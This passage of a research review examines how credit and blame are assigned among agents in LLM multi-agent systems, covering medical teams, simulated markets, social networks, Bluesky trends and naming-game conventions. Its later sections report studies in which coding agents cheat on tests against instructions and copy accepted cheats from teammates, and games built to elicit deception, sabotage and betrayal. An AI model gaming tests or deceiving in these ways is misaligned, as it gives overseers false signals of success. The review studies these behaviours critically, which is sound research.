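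The ranking of the agents can also change with the outcome being measured. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical consultation in which one agent assigns the case, specialists discuss it, a lead physician summarises the discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and safety. They started with GPT-5-mini for every agent, replaced one agent's model at a time with a version of Qwen 3.5, and tested the team on 100 diagnostic questions and 200 questions about medical ethics.

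The agents' rankings on the two sets of questions were nearly opposite. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 percentage points, the largest improvement for any role. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8. Replacing the models of the specialists, the agent that assigns cases and the reasoning reviewer together raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering accuracy. Deleting three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

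These differences are small for tests of this size. One percentage point of diagnostic accuracy is one question, and 4 points on the ethics test are eight questions. The same ethics questions also seem to have been used to choose the agents and to measure the improvement, which would favour changes that happened to work on those questions. The reversal is therefore a good reason to score a medical team on more than one outcome, but weak evidence about which of its agents are less ethical.

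### Credit as a training reward

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method that uses credit scores to train a team. A planner divides a question into subtasks and workers search for the answers, with one model playing all the roles. Each worker receives a shared reward for a correct final answer, a reward for using tools properly, and its own credit. This credit is a leave-one-out effect, although SHARP's name refers to Shapley values. SHARP masks the worker's contribution, keeps the other agents' interactions unchanged, and compares whether the answer is correct with and without it. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, which avoids having to delete the planner. Negative worker credits count as zero in this average, so the planner's credit contains no penalty for a harmful subtask.

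SHARP averaged 32.6 across four question-answering benchmarks, and the best competing team, which trained without individual credit, averaged 30.8. On one of these benchmarks, accuracy was 47.0% with no individual credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only, and 50.8% with credit for both. Crediting both roles raised accuracy by 3.8 points, more than the separate gains of 0.6 and 1.0 points combined.

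After training, about 13% of the workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The paper suggests that much of the remaining work may be redundant or neutral. But two workers who find the same essential fact both get zero credit, so some of the 83% with no credit may have done work the team needed.

### Tracing credit through a single run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate credit without removing any agents. For each part of the final answer that earns points, a language model traces back through the agents' messages to find which agents supplied the necessary content. If one agent finds a key fact, another rephrases it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original, the first and third share the credit equally and the second gets none. Two agents also share the credit if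 either supplied enough information alone, so they don't both get zero for duplicating each other.

In a test on 50 medical questions, three agents worked on separate parts of each answer. The method's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with those from exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out, and it needed a seventh as many calls to a language model as the exact calculation. The setting was favourable because the agents did not interact and the researchers excluded scoring criteria on which their judge was inconsistent. The method also sometimes misjudged redundancy. In one case, two agents both identified a tropical skin disease, but the method credited only one because the other had stated the diagnosis too definitely.

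The scores measure what each agent contributed to one run, not everything it could do. Jiang and colleagues built a team in which several specialists worked in parallel and a last agent combined and formatted their results. The last agent added almost no content and received little credit, but deliberately disrupting its work could ruin the whole answer. The sixth apple harvester could likewise do far more damage under an attacker's control than its contribution suggested.

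Identifying which agent caused a failure is a separate task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark, a collection of failure records from 127 teams. Each record is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. A later benchmark paper, *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argues that such records should also include the inputs and context each agent received, because developers use this information to find errors.

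## Simulated societies: who caused a crash and who carried a trend

Unlike a programming or trading team, the agents in a simulated society have no common task to succeed or fail at. Researchers instead study outcomes of the whole population, such as wild price swings, split opinions or the spread of a topic. Two papers from 2026 divide such outcomes among the agents using the Shapley value or a closely related method. One reruns a simulation with some actions replaced, while the other divides up a fixed record of what people did, so their scores measure different things.

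### Replacing single actions with safe ones

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PAWN, studied three simulations with language-model agents in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They treated each action, meaning one agent's choice at one step, as a component, so an economy with ten agents and 34 steps has 340 components. To remove an action, they replaced it with one that experts consider safe.

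| Simulation | Agents | Average steps | Agents' choices | Outcome | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent | 10 | 33.8 | Whether to work, how much to spend | Volatility of inflation | Work and spend at a rate of 80% |
| TwinMarket | 10 | 27.2 | Buy, sell or hold ten stock indices | Volatility of the market | Hold |
| SocialNetwork | 20 | 20.6 | Post, like, dislike or ignore | Variance of beliefs | Do nothing |

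In the first two simulations, the risk at step t is

R(t) = 0.94 × R(t − 1) + 0.06 × e(t − 1)²,

where e is the difference between one step's inflation (or market return) and the previous step's. An extreme event happens when the risk first passes a threshold chosen by experts. Because e is squared, a sudden boom counts as much as a crash, so a "market crash" here is a burst of volatility in either direction.

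In the social network, language models choose the actions, but a formula updates the beliefs. Liking a post moves a user's belief towards it, disliking it moves the belief away, and a post that gets more likes than dislikes makes its author's belief more extreme.

An agent can be blamed only for actions that differ from the safe action. An agent that always works and spends at the 80% rate scores exactly zero, because replacing its actions with the safe one changes nothing. An investor who holds throughout a sell-off also scores zero, even if the shortage of buyers made prices collapse.

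### What the replay holds fixed

To calculate v(S), the program keeps the actions in S as they happened, replaces all the others with safe ones, and runs the simulator to the end. It then subtracts the risk of a run in which every action is safe. Tang and colleagues estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the actions, and added up the values by agent, step and type of behaviour.

Tang and colleagues call this procedure re-simulation, but only the environment responds to a removal. Prices, wages and beliefs change, while the program makes the remaining agents repeat their original choices. This keeps the calculation practical, because a thousand orderings of 340 actions require about 340,000 runs, and having language models choose again in each one would take an enormous amount of computation.

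An invented example shows what the forced choices leave out. Trader A sells 60 shares on Monday, and the price falls by 6. Trader B sees the fall and sells 40 shares on Tuesday, and the price falls by another 6, because A's sale has used up the most willing buyers. In a calm market, B's sale would have lowered the price by only 4.

| What happens | Total fall in price |
|---|---|
| Both sell | 12 |
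| A holds, and B repeats its sale | 4 |
| A holds, and B chooses again and also holds | 0 |
| A sells, and B holds | 6 |

With forced choices, A's Shapley value is 7, the average of its contributions when it sells first (6) and when it sells after B (8). B's value is 5. If B can instead choose again, removing A's sale prevents the entire fall. Forcing the choices therefore shifts blame from A, who started the panic, to B, who followed.

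Triantafyllou and colleagues use "state-specific effect" to mean the part of an action's effect that remains when every later action stays fixed. In their sepsis simulation, this measure left out nearly half of one treatment's benefit. Nobody has measured how much it would leave out in these simulated markets, but the share could be large, since a panic consists mainly of traders reacting to one another.

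Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) alters one step, runs the system forward under the same policy so that later actions can change, and compares the distribution of outcomes with the original. The method needs repeated runs because a language model may produce different actions each time. So far Shah has validated it only on artificial examples with known answers.

Any replay also has to reproduce the original run when nothing has been removed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where an agent's tools fail at random. They saved 24 intermediate states, restored each one and continued with a fixed program. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a 5% failure rate, and in 20 of the 24 at a 20% failure rate.

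Five copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. The saved states lacked the current position in the random number sequence, and saving it made all 24 continuations match. Tang and colleagues do not report comparing an unedited replay with the original run. The omission is harmless if their simulators are deterministic once the actions are fixed, but the paper does not establish that they are.

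### Deletion tests and the settings where Shapley values lost

To test the scores, Tang and colleagues replaced the three or ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how much the final risk fell. They compared Shapley values with random scores and with scores from two language-model judges that read the record of the run. One judge used a list of typical failures in multi-agent systems, and the other rated each action's contribution directly. A fourth baseline is labelled AgenTracer, after a model trained to find the decisive error in a failed run, but Tang and colleagues used leave-one-out effects in place of that model.

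They ran each simulation with five language models, from GPT-4o mini to DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows the average percentage fall in risk across the five models, and a negative number means the risk rose.

| Actions replaced | Shapley values | Leave-one-out | Judge with failure list | Judge rating directly | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, 3 | 20 | −5 | −16 | −16 | −22 |
| EconAgent, 10 | 37 | 14 | −5 | 1 | 5 |
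| TwinMarket, 3 | 38 | 34 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| TwinMarket, 10 | 60 | 43 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| SocialNetwork, 3 | 11 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| SocialNetwork, 10 | 22 | 22 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Shapley values came first in 24 of the 30 comparisons and lost the other six to leave-one-out. Four of the losses were in the social network and two in the market, and five of the six involved replacing only three actions. Leave-one-out measures the exact change from replacing one action in the real history, so it is plausible that it works well when the analyst replaces very few. With ten replacements, the interactions among them matter more. The count of 24 may be slightly off, because the market results for three actions are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

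The judges did about as well as random scores in the market and the social network. Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked judges to imagine a team without one of its agents.

In the economic simulation with Qwen-Plus, replacing the three actions that Shapley values ranked as most dangerous raised the risk by 32%, and replacing three random actions raised it by 86%. Evidently, a safe replacement can add risk when other agents' actions remain unsafe. If an agent works and spends normally for a single month while everyone else repeats their old choices, inflation may jump and then jump back, and this measure of risk counts both jumps.

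The test also uses the same safe actions and forced choices as the scores. It confirms that the scores predict what happens in these replays, but it doesn't show whether they predict what would happen if the other agents could react.

### Do a few agents drive extreme events?

Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives an extreme event. As evidence, they calculated the Gini coefficient of the absolute values of the agents' total scores and treated results above 0.4 as high. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. It equals the average difference between two randomly chosen members, divided by twice the average amount.

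The paper gives no benchmark for these numbers, but a short calculation supplies one. Suppose there are no ringleaders, and each agent's total is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Let μ be the average absolute value of a draw. For any two numbers x and y, the larger of |x| and |y| equals half of |x + y| + |x − y|. Both x + y and x − y are normally distributed with √2 times the original spread, so the larger absolute value averages √2 × μ. The two absolute values together average 2μ, so the smaller one averages 2μ − √2 × μ, and the difference between them averages (2√2 − 2)μ. Dividing by 2μ gives a Gini coefficient of

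√2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

The expected result is a little lower in small groups. *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (De la Peña, Yao and Zou, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the coefficient, one that divides by n² and one that divides by n(n − 1). Tang and colleagues use the first, which includes each agent's zero difference from itself. These zeros lower the expected result to about 0.38 for ten agents and 0.40 for twenty.

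| Simulation | Gini coefficient across the five models | Average | Benchmark without ringleaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| TwinMarket | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SocialNetwork | 0.33 to 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

If scores were random and normally distributed, the top fifth of a large group of agents would hold 44% of the total absolute score, so random scores can easily look like the work of a few agents. Scores in the social network are no more concentrated than this benchmark, while those in the market are somewhat more concentrated and those in the economy clearly more. Tang and colleagues used normally distributed random scores as a baseline in their deletion tests, but did not calculate how concentrated such scores would be.

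A normal distribution is only one possible benchmark. If the absolute totals instead followed an exponential distribution, which produces more very large values, the Gini coefficient would be 0.5, or 0.45 for ten agents with this formula. The market's average of 0.46 would then be unremarkable too, and the economy would be the only simulation in which some agents still seemed to matter unusually much.

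The deletion tests show that the scores carry information about individual actions, but a Gini coefficient of this size does not show that a few agents drove the event. Taking absolute values also gives an agent that reduced the risk the same weight as one that raised it, so a high coefficient might come from a few agents that kept the event from being worse.

Running the same society many times and checking whether the same agents consistently score highest would give more direct evidence. In one simulated market, the agent with the highest score had a prompt that favoured short-term trading, and the agent with the lowest had a long-term strategy. It is reasonable to hypothesise that short-term traders cause more of the volatility, but a single run cannot test this.

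The same kind of benchmark changes another of the paper's conclusions, that agents tend to raise or lower risk together. The measure divides the absolute value of the agents' combined score at each step by the sum of their absolute scores, then averages over the steps. It would be 1 if all the agents pushed in the same direction. Independent normal scores would give roughly 1/√n, or about 0.3 for ten agents and 0.22 for twenty. The market's results (0.25 to 0.35) therefore show no sign of agents moving together, while the results for the economy (0.37 to 0.60) and the social network (0.42 to 0.73) do. There is good evidence that many agents in the social network pushed the same way at once, though little evidence of ringleaders.

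Tang and colleagues also distinguish dormant risks from sudden shocks by finding the step at which the accumulated scores first exceed 90% of the threshold. In the economy, an average of 46% to 79% of the run remained after that step, which is strong evidence of an early cause. The averages were 2.5% to 22% for the market and below 2% for the social network. These low averages are harder to interpret as shocks, because a risk that grew by the same amount at every step would also leave only about 10% of the run.

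### Dividing a trend among 1.67 million people

Even with forced choices, rerunning a simulation for thousands of coalitions is impractical when there are a million agents. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns. Its main study uses real people, the 1,671,587 users active on the social network Bluesky between 7 and 20 April 2026. It follows five topics: a technology topic called Mythos, Donald Trump's tariffs, the Masters golf tournament, Earth Day and WrestleMania.

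The paper describes each user by three numbers for each topic: a = log(1 + followers), b = log(1 + posts on the topic) and c = log(1 + replies received to those posts). If A, B and C are the averages of these numbers over all users, the topic's "heat" is

f = log(1 + A × B × C).

To divide the heat among the users, the paper adapts a method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for games with infinitely many tiny players. The ordinary Shapley value adds whole players one at a time. The Aumann–Shapley method raises everyone's numbers together, from zero to their actual values, and at each instant credits each user with the rise in heat that comes from the growth in that user's own numbers. If z(i, d) is the dth number of user i, and τ is the fraction of the way from zero, the user's credit is

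φ(i) = Σ z(i, d) × ∫₀¹ [∂f / ∂z(i, d)] dτ,

where the sum runs over the three numbers and the slope in square brackets applies when everyone's numbers stand at τ times their actual values. The credits add up to the total heat.

For this indicator, the integral has a simple answer. A small increase in τ raises A, B and C by the same percentage, so each of them accounts for exactly a third of the rise in their product, and therefore of the rise in heat. This is true at every point along the path. Within each third, users receive credit in proportion to what they add to the average. A user's share of the heat is therefore

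1/3 × [ a(i)/Σa + b(i)/Σb + c(i)/Σc ],

the average of three ordinary shares: the user's share of all the log followers, of all the log posts and of all the log replies. Someone with 1% of the first, 4% of the second and 10% of the third gets 5% of the heat. The paper's program calculates the shares of all 1.67 million users in about 9 milliseconds, compared with roughly 15 minutes for sampled Shapley values on the same computer.

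The formula makes some of the results less surprising. For Mythos, the least-followed 90% of users carry 76% of the heat, which is less than an equal division would give them, though the paper concludes that this "long tail" dominates. The logarithms also shrink the differences between users. An account with a million followers has 10,000 times as many as an account with 100, but its log is only three times as large.

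Users also get credit for their followers even if they ignore the topic. Only about 5,000 to 10,000 users, less than 1% of the total, were active on each topic. Nearly all of the third of the heat assigned for followers therefore goes to accounts that never posted about the topic.

The most-followed 10% of users account for 24% of the heat. The shares under the paper's simplest indicator, the average of a + b + c, imply that these users have about 17% of the log followers. Their shares of the log posts and log replies must then average about 27% to bring their share of the heat to 24%.

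Separating the followers also makes a contrast between topics clearer. On each topic's peak day, the most-followed 1% carried 8.0% of the heat for Earth Day and 1.8% for WrestleMania. Without the follower third, their average share of the log posts and log replies was about 11% for Earth Day and under 2% for WrestleMania. This fits the paper's suggestion that media and advocacy accounts led the discussion of Earth Day, while ordinary fans led that of WrestleMania.

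### A biased sample of 100

Simulations often have only 10 to 100 agents, and their designers might base them on prominent people. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* imitates this by ranking users on a combination of follower count and activity on the topic, keeping the top 5%, and drawing 100 of them at random. About 20 of the 100 belong to the most-followed 1%. In these samples, the most-followed 10% of all users account for 48% of the heat for Mythos, twice their share at full scale. The paper presents this as a plausible way for small studies to choose their agents, but does not survey how they do it.

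Larger samples help only if they include different people. The table shows the share of the Mythos heat carried by the most-followed 10%, averaged over ten samples of each kind.

| Sample size | Biased sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.0% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 50.1% | 23.9% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 19.1% |
| 100,000 | 47.5% | 23.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 25.2% | 23.6% |
| All 1,671,587 users | 23.6% | 23.6% |

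The biased share stays near 50% until the sample is much larger than the pool of about 83,580 prominent users and has to include many ordinary ones. A random sample of 100,000 comes within 0.2 percentage points of the full result. The paper argues that indicators like this one require analysis at full scale, but judging by its own results, a large enough random sample would probably do.

Random samples of 100 users fail for a different reason. So few users are active on a topic that more than half of these samples would contain nobody who posted about it, leaving zero heat to divide into shares. Even a biased sample would include at most about a dozen active users, so the shares depend heavily on which ones are drawn. The paper describes the shifts for individual topics under the heat indicator as only indicative. However, the most-followed 1% gained share in the biased samples for all five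 topics and all four indicators tested in the paper.

### What the scaling theorem rules out

The paper's Attribution Scaling Bias theorem shows that a simple correction can always turn the shares from a small sample into the full-scale ones when the indicator is an average of some quantity calculated separately for each user. Each sampled user's share then differs from that user's full-scale share by the same factor. When the indicator depends on combinations of users, there may be no such factor.

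A version of the paper's three-user example shows why. The users have values 1, 1 and 2, and the indicator is proportional to the sum of the products of all pairs, which is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 5. The two members of a pair split its product equally, so the first two users get 1.5 each and the third gets 2, or 30%, 30% and 40%. In a sample of only the first and third users, one pair remains and each user gets 50%. To match the full result, the first user's share must be multiplied by 0.6 and the third user's by 0.8. No single factor works for both, because leaving out the second user removes a different interaction from each.

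On the Bluesky data, even the best single factor left errors of 10% to 30% for the heat indicator and about 90% or more for two measures of inequality. Users still kept nearly the same ranking within each sample. The correlation between their order in the sample and at full scale was at least 0.98 in every Mythos sample.

However, the theorem does not explain the jump from 24% to 48%. Under the simple average of a + b + c, for which a correcting factor always exists, the share of the most-followed 10% rises even more, from 17% to 96%. Multiplying every share by the same factor cannot fix this, because the ratio between that group and everyone else stays at 96 to 4. The factor recovers the full-scale shares of the people in the sample, but a group's total also depends on its members who were not sampled. To correct the total, a researcher would have to know how the sample was drawn and give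 more weight to the kinds of users it underrepresents.

### Who makes up a trend, and what would change without them

The Bluesky study doesn't rerun anything, so its scores describe who makes up the indicator, not what would have happened without a particular user. The formula takes every other user's posts and replies as given. But if a popular account had stayed silent, the people who replied to it might have said nothing or replied to someone else, and others who first heard of the topic from that account might never have posted. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* states that saying an agent "drove" a trend is "not a claim of counterfactual causation".

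In the example of the two traders, the three approaches treat A's sale differently:

| Approach | Does the price respond? | Does B choose again? | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the record of sales | No | No | A made 60% of the sales |
| Replay with forced choices | Yes | No | Without A's sale, the price falls by 4 |
| Full re-simulation | Yes | Yes | Without A's sale, the price does not fall |

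The replay by Tang and colleagues is a real, though limited, intervention because it changes an action and recalculates the economy. The Bluesky scores are closer to a tally of how much each participant took part in a trend. They are useful for describing who took part, but they cannot show who persuaded others to join.

That description depends heavily on where the Aumann–Shapley path starts. The paper normally starts from zero, which divides up all of the heat. In samples of 10,000 users, starting from the first day's values instead gave a ranking of users almost unrelated to the original (a rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 would mean the same order). The users who make up most of a topic's heat are therefore not generally the ones who account for its change since the first day, and a question about who carried a trend could refer to either group.

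The paper also tried its method on three simulations, replacing the actions of the five highest-scoring agents at a single step. The risk fell by 76% in an economy of ten agents, 32% in a social network of 20 and 1.5% in one of 1,000. Replacing the actions of five randomly chosen agents lowered it by 40%, 21% and 0.2%. Leave-one-out effects did as well as the path integral in all three, so these tests give no reason to prefer it for small societies, where leave-one-out is also easy to calculate.

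*From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a position paper about simulated online communities, argues that simulations meant to guide policy should specify whether they are testing for necessary or sufficient causes. A moderator deciding whether to suspend an account may want to know whether the account was necessary for a harmful trend to spread. Someone trying to anticipate the next such trend may want to know whether similar posts are sufficient to start one in a quiet community.

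The Shapley values in Tang and colleagues' simulations mix the two measures. When an action comes last in a random order, all the other actions are already as they happened, so its credit measures whether the event depended on it. When it comes first, all the other actions are safe ones, so its credit measures how much risk it can create alone. Reporting these two numbers separately would be more useful to a regulator than averaging them with the credits from every position in between, and would require only two extra runs per action, plus the original run and the all-safe one.

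Even a full re-simulation shows only how the simulated agents would have behaved. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested language models on 30 classic social experiments in which researchers changed one factor and recorded how people responded. The best model scored 0.847 when asked to judge the direction of the effects, but only 0.453 when it had to reproduce them by simulating the participants. So removing a trader from a simulated market and letting the others react could correctly identify what caused the simulated crash but still be wrong about a market of human traders.

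## Changing an agent's behaviour: conventions and cheating that spread

Spinnato also proposed altering an agent's behaviour instead of removing it. Tang and colleagues did this for single actions, but their replays forced every other agent to repeat its original choices. In the experiments below, some agents behave differently for an entire run and the others can react, so the change can spread.

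### Overturning a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied populations of language models playing a naming game. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from the same list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees its last few interactions, usually five. Its prompt describes a game with one other player and does not mention a population, so nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

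Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, yet all 40 populations settled on M. The bias appeared only as the agents built up different histories, so testing an agent before it had met any others would not have revealed it. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

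The researchers then started with populations in which every agent agreed on one letter, except for some committed agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
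| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations abandoned M only when committed agents were a majority. The models are not strictly comparable, because Llama 3 had a larger population and a memory of only three interactions. For the other three models, the change had to happen within 30 rounds, so smaller groups of committed agents might have succeeded with more time.

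Centola, Becker and colleagues had earlier run a similar game with 194 people in ten groups (*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, 2018). Committed minorities won over most of their group whenever they made up at least 25% of it, and never when they were smaller. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more person than the failed one. But the two groups contained different people and each played only once, so the extra person may not fully explain the difference in outcome.

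Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the critical size of a committed group depends on the model, the population size, the two conventions and which one is already in place. Sometimes a committed group can succeed with fewer agents by first moving the population to a third convention. These experiments used fairly small or old models, but *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that newer ones, including GPT-5 mini, also follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500.

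Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognise the game from published research and reproduce its results. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that agents following a script for maintaining a convention would not abandon that convention for a minority's choice. This is a good argument against a fixed script, but a weaker one against a simple habit of repeating successes and switching after failures, which could also let a committed minority win. The committed agents changed what these populations chose under either explanation, and the dispute is about whether the results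 reveal anything new about how conventions form.

### Ten agents, four needed

A small example shows how such thresholds affect the usual scores. Suppose ten agents share a convention and will all switch to a new one if at least four of them are committed to it. Let v be 1 if the population switches and 0 if it doesn't. The components are the commitments, so removing one turns a committed agent back into an ordinary one.

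| Committed agents | Does the population switch? | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Fewest that must revert to prevent the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 6 | Yes | 0 | 1/6 | 3 |

With four committed agents, each appears to be responsible for the entire change. Adding a fifth reduces every leave-one-out effect to zero, although the outcome is the same and the original four behave as before. The Shapley value of each agent falls only from 1/4 to 1/5, because the fourth committed agent to arrive gets all the credit and each of the five is equally likely to arrive fourth. However, we can't infer a threshold from a score of 1/5, since five agents who each independently added a fifth of the outcome would have the same score.

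Altering a single agent, as Spinnato suggests, would have no effect in this population. Starting with no committed agents, an analyst could alter each of the ten agents, then each of the 45 pairs and each of the 120 groups of three, and all 175 tests would show no effect. The component therefore has to be a group of at least four. If the agents are interchangeable, the analyst only needs to vary the number of committed agents from zero to ten, which takes 11 tests instead of 1,024. If some agents have more contacts than others, the result also depends on which agents are in the group.

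Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a score that reflects the distance from a threshold. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. A voter for the winner of an 11–0 election has responsibility 1/6, because five other votes would have to change first. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1. In the example above, each committed agent has responsibility 1 when there are four, 1/2 when there are five and 1/3 when there are six. These scores don't add up to the outcome, but they distinguish an agent that was surplus from one that played no part in the change.

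Real thresholds are less sharp, especially in small populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied which of two words a population adopts when it starts without a convention. The word adopted varied between runs in small populations and became predictable only above a certain population size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words. Near a threshold, an analyst should therefore run each group size many times and report how often the population switches.

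### One accepted cheat

Cheating can spread from a single example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, so it accepted successful cheats and rejected correct programs.

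When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But these were live teams, so their members' choices determined who saw a cheat. Agents that saw a cheat may have cheated partly because they faced the same tempting problem as the teammate who cheated first, so the difference of 90 percentage points could exaggerate the effect of seeing the cheat.

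In other experiments, Vaid avoided this problem by planting the record and assigning what each agent would see. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 9 | 17 |
| 1 | 96 | 86 | 58 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 68 |

One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 52, 77 and 41 points, which is strong evidence that seeing it caused more cheating. Changing a single agent is therefore informative here, unlike in the example where four of the ten agents had to be committed. But three cheats are as redundant as the two healers. If two cheats have at least as much influence as one, removing one of the three would lower GPT-4.1's rate by no more than 8 points.

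The acceptance of the cheat also contributed to its spread. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, although the cheat was still in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Agents seem to have taken both a working method and a sign of approval from the record. Removing the cheating agent would remove both, so its score would include the effect of the check that accepted its work.

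Seeing an accepted cheat can also make agents more likely to cheat on later problems. Among agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Removing the original cheater after others have seen its work may therefore do little to reduce cheating unless those agents also lose their memory of it.

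Some models are more likely than others to copy a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In a different setting, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model often copied cheats, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. An agent's influence on a team thus depends on which models its teammates are and what kind of cheat it shows them.

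### Cheating neighbours in networks of 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without any "accepted" labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest work, and the other 191 chose for themselves. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

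This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records. Vaid assigned the shape of each network and whether the honest agents posted warnings, but not which agents would have a cheating neighbour, except for the planted cheater's own neighbours. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents in later rounds were therefore more likely both to have a cheating neighbour and to cheat, whatever the reason for the rise. One possible reason is that agents saw honest programs fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none cheated when the record was empty.

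Copying cannot explain all the cheating in the first round. About 21 agents per network cheated (11% of 191), but only six could see the planted cheater's program, so at least 15 or so must have cheated without seeing a neighbour do it. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so a planted cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread.

Given the results with planted records, copying probably explains much of the later growth in cheating. To measure how much the planted agent contributed, Vaid would need to run the same networks with that agent behaving honestly, but all 12 networks contained a cheater. The effect of the warnings is easier to interpret because Vaid assigned them. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them. Agents in the same network influence one another, so the sample for this comparison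 is effectively a handful of networks, not hundreds of independent agents.

### Changing the game around the player

Vaid's experiments also suggest that cheating can increase without a teammate's example. When agents working alone were told in their instructions that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in the comparison group, which did not receive that sentence but also differed in that its agents worked in teams and saw an empty record. The 7% cheating rate among agents working alone in the first experiment suggests that the sentence made most of the difference.

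*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) presents a system of the same name that automates this kind of intervention. Given a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, the system builds games intended to elicit it. It can change the rules and rewards, control the opponents, or alter the information and instructions that a model receives. Five models played the games with instructions to win, and another model judged whether they had attempted the behaviour. Sixty of the altered games had a matching version without the alteration.

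| Behaviour | Change in attempts (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | +14.7 | −2.7 to 35.1 |
| Exploiting loopholes | +20.0 | 1.1 to 44.4 |
| Deception | +5.9 | −4.5 to 17.6 |
| Covert coordination | −0.2 | −4.3 to 3.8 |
| Betrayal | +9.4 | −15.2 to 31.9 |
| Sabotage | +16.0 | 2.0 to 32.0 |
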